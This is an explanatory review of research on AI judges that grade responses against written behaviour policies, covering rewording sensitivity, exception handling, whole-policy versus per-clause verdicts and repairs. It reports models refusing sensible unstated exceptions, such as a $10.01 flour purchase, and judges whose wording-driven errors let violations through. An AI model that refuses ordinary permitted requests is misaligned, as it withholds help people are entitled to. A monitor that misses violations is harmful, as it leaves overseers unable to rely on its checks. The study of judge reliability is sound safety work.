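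Counting only excess flips can also make a very noisy judge look stable. A judge that tossed a coin would flip half its verdicts after a rewording and half on an identical rerun, so it would have no excess flips. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which measured the effect of rewording on 25 judges, guards against this by interpreting a result only when the judge gives the same verdict on at least 90% of identical reruns. All of Weng and colleagues' judges meet that standard.

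| Judge | Jitter | Grammar | Synonyms | Exceptions first | "Should avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 1.2% |

The last four columns show excess flips. Moving exceptions to the front had a clear effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. The 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no excess. With jitter included, DeepSeek flipped about 14% of its verdicts when the exceptions moved, so its average error rate over the two wordings must have been at least 7%.

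Weng and colleagues call exception placement the universal weakness, but in their first data collection Gemini had more excess flips after a change in grammar (10.4%) than when exceptions came first (6.6%). When they collected the data again later, those figures fell to 2.1% and 2.8%, possibly because the provider had updated the model. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek still had 5.7% and 9.5% excess flips when exceptions came first.

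The researchers also wrote a second policy with a different structure. With that policy, moving the exceptions produced 7.2% excess flips for DeepSeek and 6.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 1.6% for Claude Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first policy but the least steady under the second. A developer therefore can't choose a judge based on its stability under someone else's policy.

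One case suggests how moving an exception might change a verdict. An agent had republished public-health material that carried a copyright notice, and human annotators labeled this safe. With the original policy, DeepSeek also judged it safe in all three runs. When the exception about authorization came first, DeepSeek judged it unsafe on the grounds that the agent hadn't verified its authorization to use the material. The clause applied only to *private* information, so DeepSeek seems to have ignored that qualifier once authorization became more prominent. But a judge's explanation isn't always the cause of its verdict, and the verdict also flipped when only synonyms changed.

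In another case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge labeled the refusal unsafe under the original policy. Moving an irrelevant exception to the front changed the verdict to safe, which seems correct, so the original wording doesn't always give the better verdict.

### Whether the flips are misreadings

Even with three annotators, the rewordings may not be exactly equivalent. The original example clause makes authorization *necessary* for sharing private information. The version that puts the exception first calls sharing "acceptable" once someone has verified authorization, which could mean that authorization is *sufficient*. A judge might then reasonably pass an authorized disclosure that it would otherwise have failed for another reason. The version with synonyms replaces "authorization" with "consent", but an employer can authorize the release of data about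 a person who never consented. These differences probably don't matter in most cases, but they could explain some of the flips.

Weng and colleagues also estimate how many flips are unreasonable. They count a flip as unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewording and the case is *clear*, meaning that people gave it the same label under both strict and lenient standards. For the smaller judges, 18% to 43% of flips were unreasonable. They call this range an upper bound because putting an exception first may change which duty stands out. Without that rewording, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%.

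Neither range subtracts jitter. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. For Claude Haiku, two-thirds of the cases in this analysis were clear and three of the five rewordings were equivalent. If its flips had fallen at random across cases and rewordings, about 40% would have counted as unreasonable, more than the 31% the researchers found. The excess flip rate on clear cases is more informative. After equivalent rewordings, it was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. So these judges have a problem with wording, but it affects a few percent of clear cases.

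The policies were also short, and the judges assessed the safety of agents rather than filtering training data. Some of the six rules in the main policy contain conditions, but none has an exception as explicit as the one in the dose clause. A long policy with nested exceptions could produce many more flips, while a batch of easy candidates could produce fewer.

### Changing the policy's strictness on purpose

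A judge that ignored the policy would give the same verdicts however the policy was worded. To rule this out, Weng and colleagues wrote strict and lenient versions of the policy, both covering the same six kinds of conduct. The strict version uses words like "must not" and "any", and has the judge answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version uses words like "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and has the judge lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.

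Switching from strict to lenient rules changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across all five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as expected if the judges were responding to the lower standard.

After subtracting jitter, switching to the lenient policy flipped about five times as many of Claude Haiku's verdicts as moving the exceptions did, and about seven times as many of DeepSeek's. So for large changes, the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

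The conclusion is better supported for small changes. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced between −2.5% and 6.1% excess flips, and every smaller judge had fewer excess flips from this change than from moving the exceptions. The judges may have read "should avoid" as "must not", or few of the cases may have depended on the difference, since a serious violation breaks the rule under either wording. Separating these explanations would require cases in which someone has a good reason to depart from a "should avoid" rule.

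The strict-to-lenient flips went in the right direction, but there may have been too many. The four smaller judges flipped 30% to 68% of the clear cases, which people had labeled the same way under both of their standards. Some of these flips could be legitimate, because the researchers' two policies don't exactly match the labelers' two standards. Still, a developer who adds "when in doubt, reject" to a judge's prompt should check how many verdicts on clear cases change. The experiment varied that instruction together with the rest of the wording, so its separate effect is unknown.

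Text with no bearing on the rules can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller judges' verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures include jitter, but removing such notes from a judge's prompt has no downside.

### How well models apply stated exceptions

Benchmarks with known answers can detect a judge that misreads an exception no matter how it is worded, but most ask a model to apply rules to a situation rather than grade someone else's response.

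In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models scenarios that each required five rules from a pool of 200. They had built the rules in steps, and the last step could add an exception, a conflict with another requirement, or a condition that nothing may override. The models correctly applied 34.6% of the rules with an exception, compared with 42.7% of those with a conflict and 40.6% of those with a condition that can't be overridden.

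This suggests that exceptions are only slightly harder than other complications. A rule also counted as a failure when the model never picked it out of the pool, so the low scores don't mean that models misread two-thirds of exceptions. Yu and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested exceptions that have their own exceptions. A dose clause with this structure would let the assistant repeat a prescribed dose *unless* the user says the doctor has since changed it. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented set of rules for certifying spacecraft. All seven errors were wrongful denials, which correspond to ignoring an exception. The researchers ran each of those seven questions ten more times and got 70 wrong answers, so a majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't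 have helped.

By April, the error rate on these rules had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name and version hadn't changed. The researchers' company sells a rules engine that competes with this use of language models, so they have a reason to emphasize the failures, but they also reported the improvement. A developer who tests a judge once and then uses it for months could be relying on an error rate that has since risen or fallen.

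### Exceptions that the policy doesn't state

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) studied whether models make exceptions that a rule doesn't state, which is different from applying stated ones. In one of their ten scenarios, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to pay no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people surveyed would buy it, while most models almost always refused. In another, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would accept the return, but the models usually wouldn't.

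The models applied these rules as written and did not add an exception for a cent or for damage in the post. A similar case could arise under the dose clause if a user says that the pharmacy's label reads 20 mg but doesn't mention a doctor. Most people would probably let the assistant repeat the dose. A judge that fails this response is applying the clause as written, and the developer should change the clause if that isn't the intended result. For a firm prohibition on especially dangerous help, the developer may well want a judge that never adds exceptions.

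The researchers tried to make the models answer more like people. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45 percentage points to 41. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on just 50 human answers with explanations reduced its gap more, from 43 points to 16, while fine-tuning it on yes-or-no answers alone left a gap of 29. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than explanations.

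The fine-tuned models' answers also moved closer to people's on scenarios that weren't in their training data. This could be a problem for a judge, because training it to grant sensible unstated exceptions might also lead it to stretch the stated ones. The study didn't test for this.

### Rewriting the clause

The most direct remedy for a misread clause is to rewrite it. The dose clause could become:

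> The assistant may repeat a dose of a prescription medicine if the user says their own doctor prescribed them that exact dose. It must not recommend any other dose of a prescription medicine.

This version puts the permission first, and the words "their own" and "that exact dose" are meant to prevent the two misreadings that cause false accepts. The rewording is only a guess at what would help, so the developer should run both versions on a gold set that includes cases inside and outside the exception.

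*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), which examines benchmarks that grade customer-service agents against a company's policy, supports repairing unclear clauses over patching individual verdicts. In one airline case, agents disagreed over whether a customer could make an unchangeable flight changeable by first upgrading to another cabin. The policy didn't settle this, but the benchmark counted only one answer as correct. The paper reports that fixing single tasks leaves the unclear clause to cause new conflicts, while fixing the clause carries over to other tasks. Some such disagreements reflect real ambiguity, which the policy's writers have to resolve.

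*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic version based on legal practice. The researchers revise rules that produce conflicting interpretations and give the model instructions for interpreting rules, much as courts use established principles to read statutes.

A developer can also convert the rules into a fixed scoring specification before judging begins. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and found that scores stayed relatively stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the original criteria. The method also adjusts the scores afterwards, which may account for part of the stability. If the specification contains a misreading of the rules, the judge will apply that misreading consistently.

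### Adding worked cases

A worked case shows the judge how a clause applies to a particular example. The closest evidence comes from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on real rules for airline baggage fees, basketball trades and taxes, and compared their accuracy with and without one solved problem in the prompt.

| Task | Model | No solved problem | One solved problem |
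|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees, easiest | GPT-4o | 2% | 32% |
| Baggage fees, hardest | o1-preview | 21% | 46% |
| Basketball trades, easiest | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 58% |
| Basketball trades, hardest | Llama 3.1 405B | 28% | 10% |

The solved problem helped every model with the easiest and hardest baggage problems, though the gains on the hardest ones were often only a few points. The results for basketball trades were mixed, and most models did worse on the hardest trades. One reason may be that all baggage problems follow much the same procedure, while different trades depend on different rules. If so, a worked case about repeating a prescribed dose should help a judge with other dose questions but might help little with the rest of the policy, or even mislead the judge. The models all date from 2024 and the tasks involved a lot of arithmetic, so the gains may not be the same size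 for current judges.

### Asking first whether the exception applies

A developer can also have the judge check whether an exception applies before it gives a verdict. Simpson and colleagues tried something similar by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to check each exemption separately. Wrongful denials fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. In a filter, this change would have led to slightly fewer false rejects and many more false accepts.

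Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, got better results with a judge they trained for the purpose. The judge describes the input, states what the policy covers, and works out whether the input complies before it answers. On policies that weren't in its training data, its F1 score was 88.2% with these steps and 86.6% without them. The steps made it more than four times slower. When it could skip them on policies it classified as easy, it scored the same 88.2% in about two-thirds of the time it took when it always used them.

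On the same test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was designed to read policies, scored lower with more reasoning, dropping from 86.7% at its low reasoning setting to 77.7% at its high one. None of these scores separates out the cases that depended on an exception.

Telling a model to check every exemption could encourage it to find one that applies. Asking about a fact in the conversation, such as "Does the user say their doctor prescribed this dose?", may make that less likely. This seems worth trying, but neither study tested it.

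### Judging under several wordings

If wording affects verdicts, a developer can judge each example under several equivalent wordings and combine the results. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects general judgments of quality. They wrote each judging prompt in five ways and measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Repeated runs of the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89, but different wordings averaged only about 0.40. Human annotators who received the same set of wordings reached 0.80. Judges were more consistent on concrete questions, such as whether the evidence supported an answer (0.69), than on the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

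Combining all five wordings costs five times as much as using one. A selective version of the method achieved 86% of the robustness gained by combining all five, at about twice the cost of using one.

Combining different judges may also help. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, two judges both flipped fewer than a fifth of the examples that at least one of them flipped. Judges therefore seem to share flips caused by wording less than they share other errors, so a majority vote should remove many of these flips. Weng and colleagues left testing this to future work.

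To find a misreading that persists under every wording, a developer has to change the example and keep the policy fixed. In the dose example, "my doctor prescribed 20 mg" could become "my sister takes 20 mg" while the response still tells the user to take 20 mg, which changes the correct verdict from pass to fail. A judge that passes both versions is applying the exception when its condition isn't met, and a judge that fails both is probably ignoring it.

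## Comparing verdicts on the whole policy with verdicts on single clauses

A judge can read a clause differently depending on the clauses around it, so a developer has to decide how much of the policy to put in each prompt.

### Three ways to supply the policy

The simplest choice is to give the judge the whole policy and ask for one verdict. A developer can instead give the judge only a few clauses that seem relevant, usually found by searching for text that resembles the example. The judge can also check one clause per call, in which case the example fails if it breaks any clause.

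Suppose a policy has 57 clauses of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and each conversation has 1,000 tokens.

| What the judge reads | Input tokens per example | Clauses it can miss | Context it lacks | Priority rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full policy, in one call | 29,500 | Any it skims over | None | Present, but it may misapply them |
| Five retrieved clauses, in one call | 3,500 | Any that the search didn't find | Exceptions and definitions in other clauses | Absent unless the developer always adds them |
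| One clause per call, in 57 calls | 85,500 | None | Everything outside the clause | Absent unless the developer adds them to every call |

Checking one clause per call uses the most tokens because the judge has to read the conversation 57 times. The relative difference is even larger when clauses are very short. If each clause had 10 tokens, judging the whole policy in one call would take 1,570 tokens per example, and separate calls would take 57,570.

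A judge that sees a rule without its exception will apply the rule alone, as with the single principles in Constitutional AI. If one clause bans recommending doses and another permits repeating a prescribed dose, a response that fails the first clause is discarded even if the judge finds that the second permits it, because one failure is enough.

A judge that sees only one clause can also miss priority rules. A policy might ask for short answers but let users override that. If a user asks for a detailed explanation and the judge sees only the clause about short answers, it may fail an answer that follows the full policy. A developer can avoid this by including the priority rules, and any clause that the current one refers to, in every call.

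### Testing 57 rules together and apart

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last of these methods in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They took 57 rules from the September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and shortened each to roughly its section title, such as "Be warm" or "Protect people's privacy". They left out the ranking that determines which rule takes precedence in a conflict.

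Six models judged 500 scenarios, each containing a user's prompt and an assistant's response. The scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations, a collection of unexpected AI behavior, and a set of prompts designed to stress-test model specifications. For each scenario, each model answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the response broke the rules, both with all 57 rules in one prompt and with each rule in a separate call. The researchers repeated every call five times and averaged the results.

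They score "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1. A judge is *inconsistent* on a scenario if

verdict on all the rules ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

If any separate call returns "yes", the verdict on the whole set should be "yes". If one call returns "unsure" and the rest return "no", the verdict on the whole set should be "unsure".

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two randomly chosen rules. The rate rose as the researchers added rules, reaching 40% to 80% with all 57, depending on the judge.

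In one version of the test, the judges had to list a verdict for each of the 57 rules before giving an overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched the list, but the list differed from the verdicts the same judge gave when it saw each rule alone. The mismatch between whole-policy and single-rule verdicts therefore didn't arise simply because the judges were bad at combining answers.

Depending on the judge, adding the other rules to the prompt led to a statistically significant change in the number of violations found for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, and nearly all of these changes were decreases.

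Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who asks whether melatonin is safe for their 10-year-old. The parent wants a yes or no without a lecture about consulting doctors, and asks what the assistant would do. The assistant says melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose range, and adds that it would "probably try it for a few weeks".

Claude Haiku 5.5 first judged a response against a single rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It found a violation because the response gave specific doses and a personal recommendation for a child. When the prompt contained all 57 rules, it considered the same issue, noted that the response might need a safety disclaimer, and concluded there were no major violations.

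### How much of the gap is random error

Some of the growth with the number of rules would happen even if the other rules had no effect on how a judge reads each one. Separate calls give the judge 57 chances to report a violation, and one mistaken "yes" decides the result. Suppose each call wrongly flags 1% of compliant examples, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

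1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44%

If the judge correctly passed all the compliant examples when it read the rules together, its verdicts on the individual rules would be inconsistent with that result for 44% of the examples with 57 rules, but only 2% with two rules. This would happen even if its interpretation of the rules stayed the same.

Liao and colleagues ran two checks for random variation. The first measures how often repeated runs of the same judgment disagree, and uses the formula

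expected inconsistency = average disagreement between repeated runs + ½ Σ (f − m)²

Here f is the probability of an answer when the judge sees all the rules, m is the probability of that answer when the researchers combine the separate calls, and the sum is over the three possible answers. As the number of rules grew, inconsistency rose, while disagreement between runs stayed low and fairly constant.

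That check alone doesn't rule out accumulated false alarms, because they also make f and m differ. In the example above, about 25 of the 44 percentage points would come from disagreement between runs, and the other 19 from the difference between f and m.

For the second, stronger check, the researchers compared the median answers from five runs of each judgment. If errors were purely random and occurred 1% of the time, at least three of five runs would wrongly flag the same rule only about once in 100,000 cases, and the accumulated false-alarm rate would fall from 44% to under 0.1%. In the experiment, the inconsistency rate hardly changed, so run-to-run variation can't be the main cause.

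This check would miss mistakes that a judge repeats every time. If a judge always misreads "Be curious" on certain responses, all five runs return the same wrong answer. Such mistakes, spread over many rules, could still explain part of the growth.

Random error explains the lean toward leniency less well. To measure that lean, the researchers compared how often a judge found each rule broken in the two settings. This comparison doesn't treat a violation of any one rule as a violation of the whole policy, so false alarms on other rules can't add up. If the judge made random errors at the same rate in both settings, it would treat about as many rules more strictly as more leniently. Error rates could be higher in separate calls, but then the way the developer presents the rules would be affecting the verdicts, and the cause of that effect would still need explaining.

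When a judge grades against the full set of rules, the other rules may change how it interprets each one, or it may pay less attention to each one. Before training, Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges, wrote about 1,600 tokens of reasoning on the full set, or about 28 per rule. According to a summary of its reasoning in the melatonin case, Claude Haiku 5.5 went through the list and mostly settled on "no".

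*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence that attention matters. It describes an experiment on judges that score an answer on several written criteria at once, in which criteria from unrelated conversations were added to the prompt. The added criteria couldn't clarify the real ones, yet Qwen3-32B changed at least one score on 80% of answers to scientific questions. At least part of the effect therefore seems to be distraction.

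### Which verdict is right

Liao and colleagues have no gold set, so their results show that the two methods disagree but not which is more accurate. They describe the judges as too lenient when given the full set of rules, but the numbers would be the same if the judges were too strict when given a single rule.

The single-rule verdict seems right in the melatonin case. It also seems right in a case where a response tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from their drunker husband. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this advice encouraged illegal behavior when it saw that rule alone, but that it encouraged safe behavior when it saw the full set of rules.

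Other cases are less convincing. In one, a user who feels that nothing is real asks for proof that they are alive. The response suggests several physical tests, including gently touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex, and advises seeing a doctor or therapist if the feeling persists. Gemma found that the response broke the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it judged that rule alone. Its reasoning began with doubts that the rule covered such a case, then leaned toward a violation because the user might be vulnerable.

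Many of the largest changes involved rules about style, including "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational". The full Model Spec explains when creativity is appropriate, but a judge that sees only the shortened rule might well fail a plain answer to a question about tax forms for not being creative. Some of the strictness in the separate calls may therefore come from removing the qualifiers.

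False alarms can make a filter discard much of the compliant data. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 candidates violate the policy. Suppose the call that checks the broken clause catches 90% of violations, and each of the other calls wrongly flags 1% of examples at random. The filter would keep about 451 of the 800 compliant examples and 11 of the 200 violating ones, so 2.5% of the kept data would violate the policy. The single judge in the earlier calculation kept 760 compliant examples, and 2.6% of its kept data violated the policy. Random false alarms remove compliant and violating examples at nearly equal rates, so they shrink the dataset without making it much cleaner.

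If each of the 57 calls wrongly rejects 1% of compliant examples and their errors are independent, together they reject about 44%. Keeping the total to 5% would require a false-alarm rate below about 0.09% per call. Real false alarms probably overlap, since an odd-looking response may trigger several rules at once. That would lower the total, to 1% if they overlapped completely. But a few vague rules with much higher error rates could push it well above 44%.

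A developer could reduce the problem by using separate calls only for the most serious prohibitions. With five such clauses and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the calls would wrongly reject about 5% of compliant examples. One call with the full policy could then cover the clauses on style and helpfulness, where a lenient reading does less damage.

### The case for reading rules together

Liao and colleagues cite the legal principles that readers should interpret a text as a whole and prefer interpretations that make its provisions compatible. Two of the 57 rules show why these principles make sense for a behavior policy. Rule 15 calls for thorough but efficient answers, and Rule 16 calls for concise and conversational ones. A strict reader who saw each rule alone could fail nearly any short answer under Rule 15 and nearly any long answer under Rule 16.

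Some rules only modify other rules. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for judging images and text against platform policies, separates rules about content from rules about context or purpose, which can change how the content rules apply. For example, a policy might forbid a type of image but allow it in some circumstances. A judge that answers a question about each rule separately and counts any "yes" as a violation would wrongly flag images that the exception allows.

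Liao and colleagues accept that rules can legitimately affect one another, but argue that the policy's writers should state how. Otherwise, a judge may soften an absolute prohibition because the surrounding rules call for warmth and helpfulness. For example, every judge was less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing other objectives when that rule appeared in a larger set. Liao and colleagues also report more leniency on three rules from the Model Spec's highest rank, which users and developers can't override: respecting the letter and spirit of instructions, staying within an agreed scope of autonomy, and trying to prevent imminent harm. However, at least one judge became stricter on the rules about autonomy and imminent harm.

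The researchers also ran the test with OpenAI's ranking restored. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two, and didn't change significantly for the sixth. When they counted only missed violations of the highest-ranked rules, every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios. So the gap isn't limited to minor matters of style, although few of the scenarios tested the most serious prohibitions.

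### Studies with reference answers

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had judges decide whether responses met specific requirements in a user's instructions, then compared their verdicts with reference labels. GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it checked one requirement per call and 70% when it checked the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% and 70%. Each score is the average of the judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. The judges wrote out their reasoning in both conditions.

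This is the best evidence here for separate calls, but the researchers' choice of test items may exaggerate the gap. Four models checked each full list in one call, and the researchers kept only the requirements on which those models disagreed, which selects items that are hard to judge as part of a list. Models also produced the reference labels, which matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 160. A user's requirements, such as a word limit and a topic to include, also depend on one another less than the clauses of a behavior policy do.

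*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found no such advantage on medical conversations. It used GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, one criterion per call | Agreement with GPT-4.1, all criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

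When the judges saw all the criteria, the two smallest agreed with GPT-4.1 more often and the two larger ones slightly less often. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so these results don't show which method is more accurate. According to the paper, related criteria may provide useful context, which its own training method would teach a judge to ignore.

Small changes on individual criteria also matter more when an example has to pass all of them. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both settings on 89% of the medical criteria, but all the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations.

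### Prompting the judge to check every rule

Liao and colleagues tried three prompts with the full set of 57 rules. The plain prompt asked only whether the response broke any rule. The second encouraged the judge to consider every rule before answering, and the third forced it to write a verdict for each one. The table shows how often each judge's answers were inconsistent with those it gave in separate calls.

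| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Compared with the plain prompt, forcing a verdict on each rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, and made no difference to Gemma. Encouragement never made a judge less consistent, and it significantly improved consistency for Gemma, GPT-OSS-120B and Muse-Glimmer. It's the safer of the two to try first, but at least 38% of scenarios remained inconsistent under every prompt.

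With the plain prompt, Gemma usually examined the rules that seemed most suspect, while Olmo sometimes focused on one rule and ignored the rest. A developer who asks for a single verdict on a long policy may therefore not know which clauses the judge considered.

### Training a judge to be consistent

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make Gemma's verdict on the full set of rules match its verdicts on the individual rules. Before training, they recorded the model's answers on each rule alone. The reward was the estimated probability that the model's new verdict on the full set matched the one those answers implied. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its single-rule answers to make the task easier.

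Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Gemma changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set of rules but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. It also wrote longer reasoning, averaging about 2,200 tokens.

The method assumes the single-rule verdicts are the ones to copy. Liao and colleagues write that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. If the untrained judge is too strict on single rules, the method teaches it to be too strict on the whole policy.

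The same training made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but it then almost always answered that a response broke the rules. Those answers could only have earned a high reward if at least one of the separate calls nearly always returned a violation. Used as a filter, this judge would discard almost every training example.

### Rewriting the rules for consistency

For the last repair, the researchers kept the judge fixed and revised the rules with a system called RuleForge, which builds on He and colleagues' earlier work on legal methods of interpretation. One model writes scenarios where different readings of the rules lead to different verdicts. Another rewrites the rules to reduce that disagreement, with a penalty for departing from their original intent. The researchers ran the system ten times and tested the two highest-scoring sets of rules.

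With Gemma as the judge, 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent under the new rules, and 4.0% went the other way. Gemma had been inconsistent on about 72% of scenarios under the original rules, so probably more than half were still inconsistent.

Both new sets contain explicit priorities and exemptions. For example, one now calls for a friendly tone "unless the user's prompt or a requested persona indicates otherwise". Such an exemption makes a rule harder to break when the judge applies that rule alone. Consistency can therefore improve because single-rule verdicts become more lenient, even if the judge misses just as many violations when it applies the full set.

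The two sets also rank the rules differently. One puts the safety and legal rules above all others, as a reader of the Model Spec would expect. The other puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second. Under that ranking, a judge could pass a response with dangerous instructions because the user had asked for them. A developer who used the second set in a filter would therefore be applying a much worse policy, even though the judge would be more consistent. RuleForge's automatic check gave both sets a perfect score for preserving the original intent, and Liao and colleagues consider both valid readings of a list that had no ranking. They also write that people should check any rules the system produces.

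### How judges handle longer policies

Most tests of long policies use judges that monitor finished products, a task similar to filtering training examples. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained judges to check conversations against any rules a business supplies, such as "Do not give discounts". Their test policies have between 1 and 91 rules, with a median of 10. Qwen3 became less accurate as the number of rules grew from one to more than 40. The policies also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

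Hoover and colleagues found that general-purpose models judge best when they check one rule at a time, so they had GPT-4o label their training data this way. They then trained a student model on these labels to give a single verdict on the whole policy. The developer needs separate calls for each rule only during labeling, and the trained judge needs one call per example.

Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels on 743 training examples that Hoover and colleagues had chosen to be harder than average. This suggests that the false-alarm rate from separate calls doesn't have to be near 44%, though removing ambiguous rules by hand probably helped. But the reviewers also checked each rule separately and failed an example if it broke any rule, so their agreement can't show whether this is the right way to combine rules that modify one another.

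The trained 8-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 73.1% on the test policies, compared with 60.7% for the Qwen3 model it started from and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Kazemi Rad and colleagues later trained AdaGuard, which did well on unfamiliar policies, to identify every rule an agent had broken. A list of broken rules is more useful to a developer than a "fail" alone, because it shows which clause is causing examples to be discarded.

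OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, its open model for applying written policies, with several policies in the same prompt. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), counts an answer as correct only if it matches the gold labels for every policy in the prompt. The larger version of the model, 120b, was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller 20b version 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%.

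Accuracy on each policy may be higher than these numbers suggest. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies were in each prompt. If there were ten and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. With five, it would be about 86%. OpenAI also reports no results with one policy per call, so we can't tell from this test how much accuracy the model lost by reading several policies together.

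A third-party guide to *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* reports that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but that early testing favored 400 to 600. The 57 rules in Liao and colleagues' experiment total fewer than 300 words, so they were about as short as the policies that testing favored. The judges were still inconsistent on 40% to 80% of scenarios, which suggests that the number of separate requirements matters as well as the length.

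Shortening the policy can also remove information the judge needs. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested policies that a model had drafted from web sources and found that summarizing them could reduce accuracy. Dividing a policy by topic is less risky if each part keeps its own definitions and exceptions. OpenAI does this with its teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which have separate prompts for subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

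### What retrieval adds and what it can lose

Retrieval also shortens the prompt, but the search step can miss the clause that decides the verdict. Its *recall* is the share of cases in which it finds that clause. If recall is 95% and the judge catches 90% of violations when it has the right clause, it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% overall. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 29 violations would then remain in the kept data instead of 20, raising their share from 2.6% to 3.7%.

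If a rule and its exception are separate entries, the search has to find both. If it finds each 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it finds both only about 90% of the time. Storing each exception with its rule avoids this.

A search for similar text seems especially likely to miss clauses that require the assistant to say something. For example, the invented clause about treatments that aren't working requires the assistant to tell users to contact their doctor. A response that breaks this clause may not mention contacting a doctor, so a search based on the response has little to match. Searching with the user's message as well should help, because the user mentions there that the readings are still high. Deliberative alignment selects policy text by category, which is a coarser method with the same weakness.

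*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compares moderating Reddit comments using a full list of rules with using only rules retrieved by looking up similar past comments. A model called Laya was right about 67.9% of the comments that broke no rule when the prompt included all the rules, and 91.7% when it included only retrieved ones. On comments that did break a rule, Laya was right only 6.3% of the time with all the rules and 6.9% with retrieved ones.

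In this test, retrieval mostly prevented false alarms. That would help a filter that discards too much good data, but Laya still did slightly worse on average than a moderator that passed every comment. A second model, Jev-compact, also did better on harmless comments with retrieved rules (87.6%, up from 61.4%), but worse on rule-breaking ones (28.7%, down from 35.3%). The prompt format changed at the same time, so retrieval may not have caused either difference.

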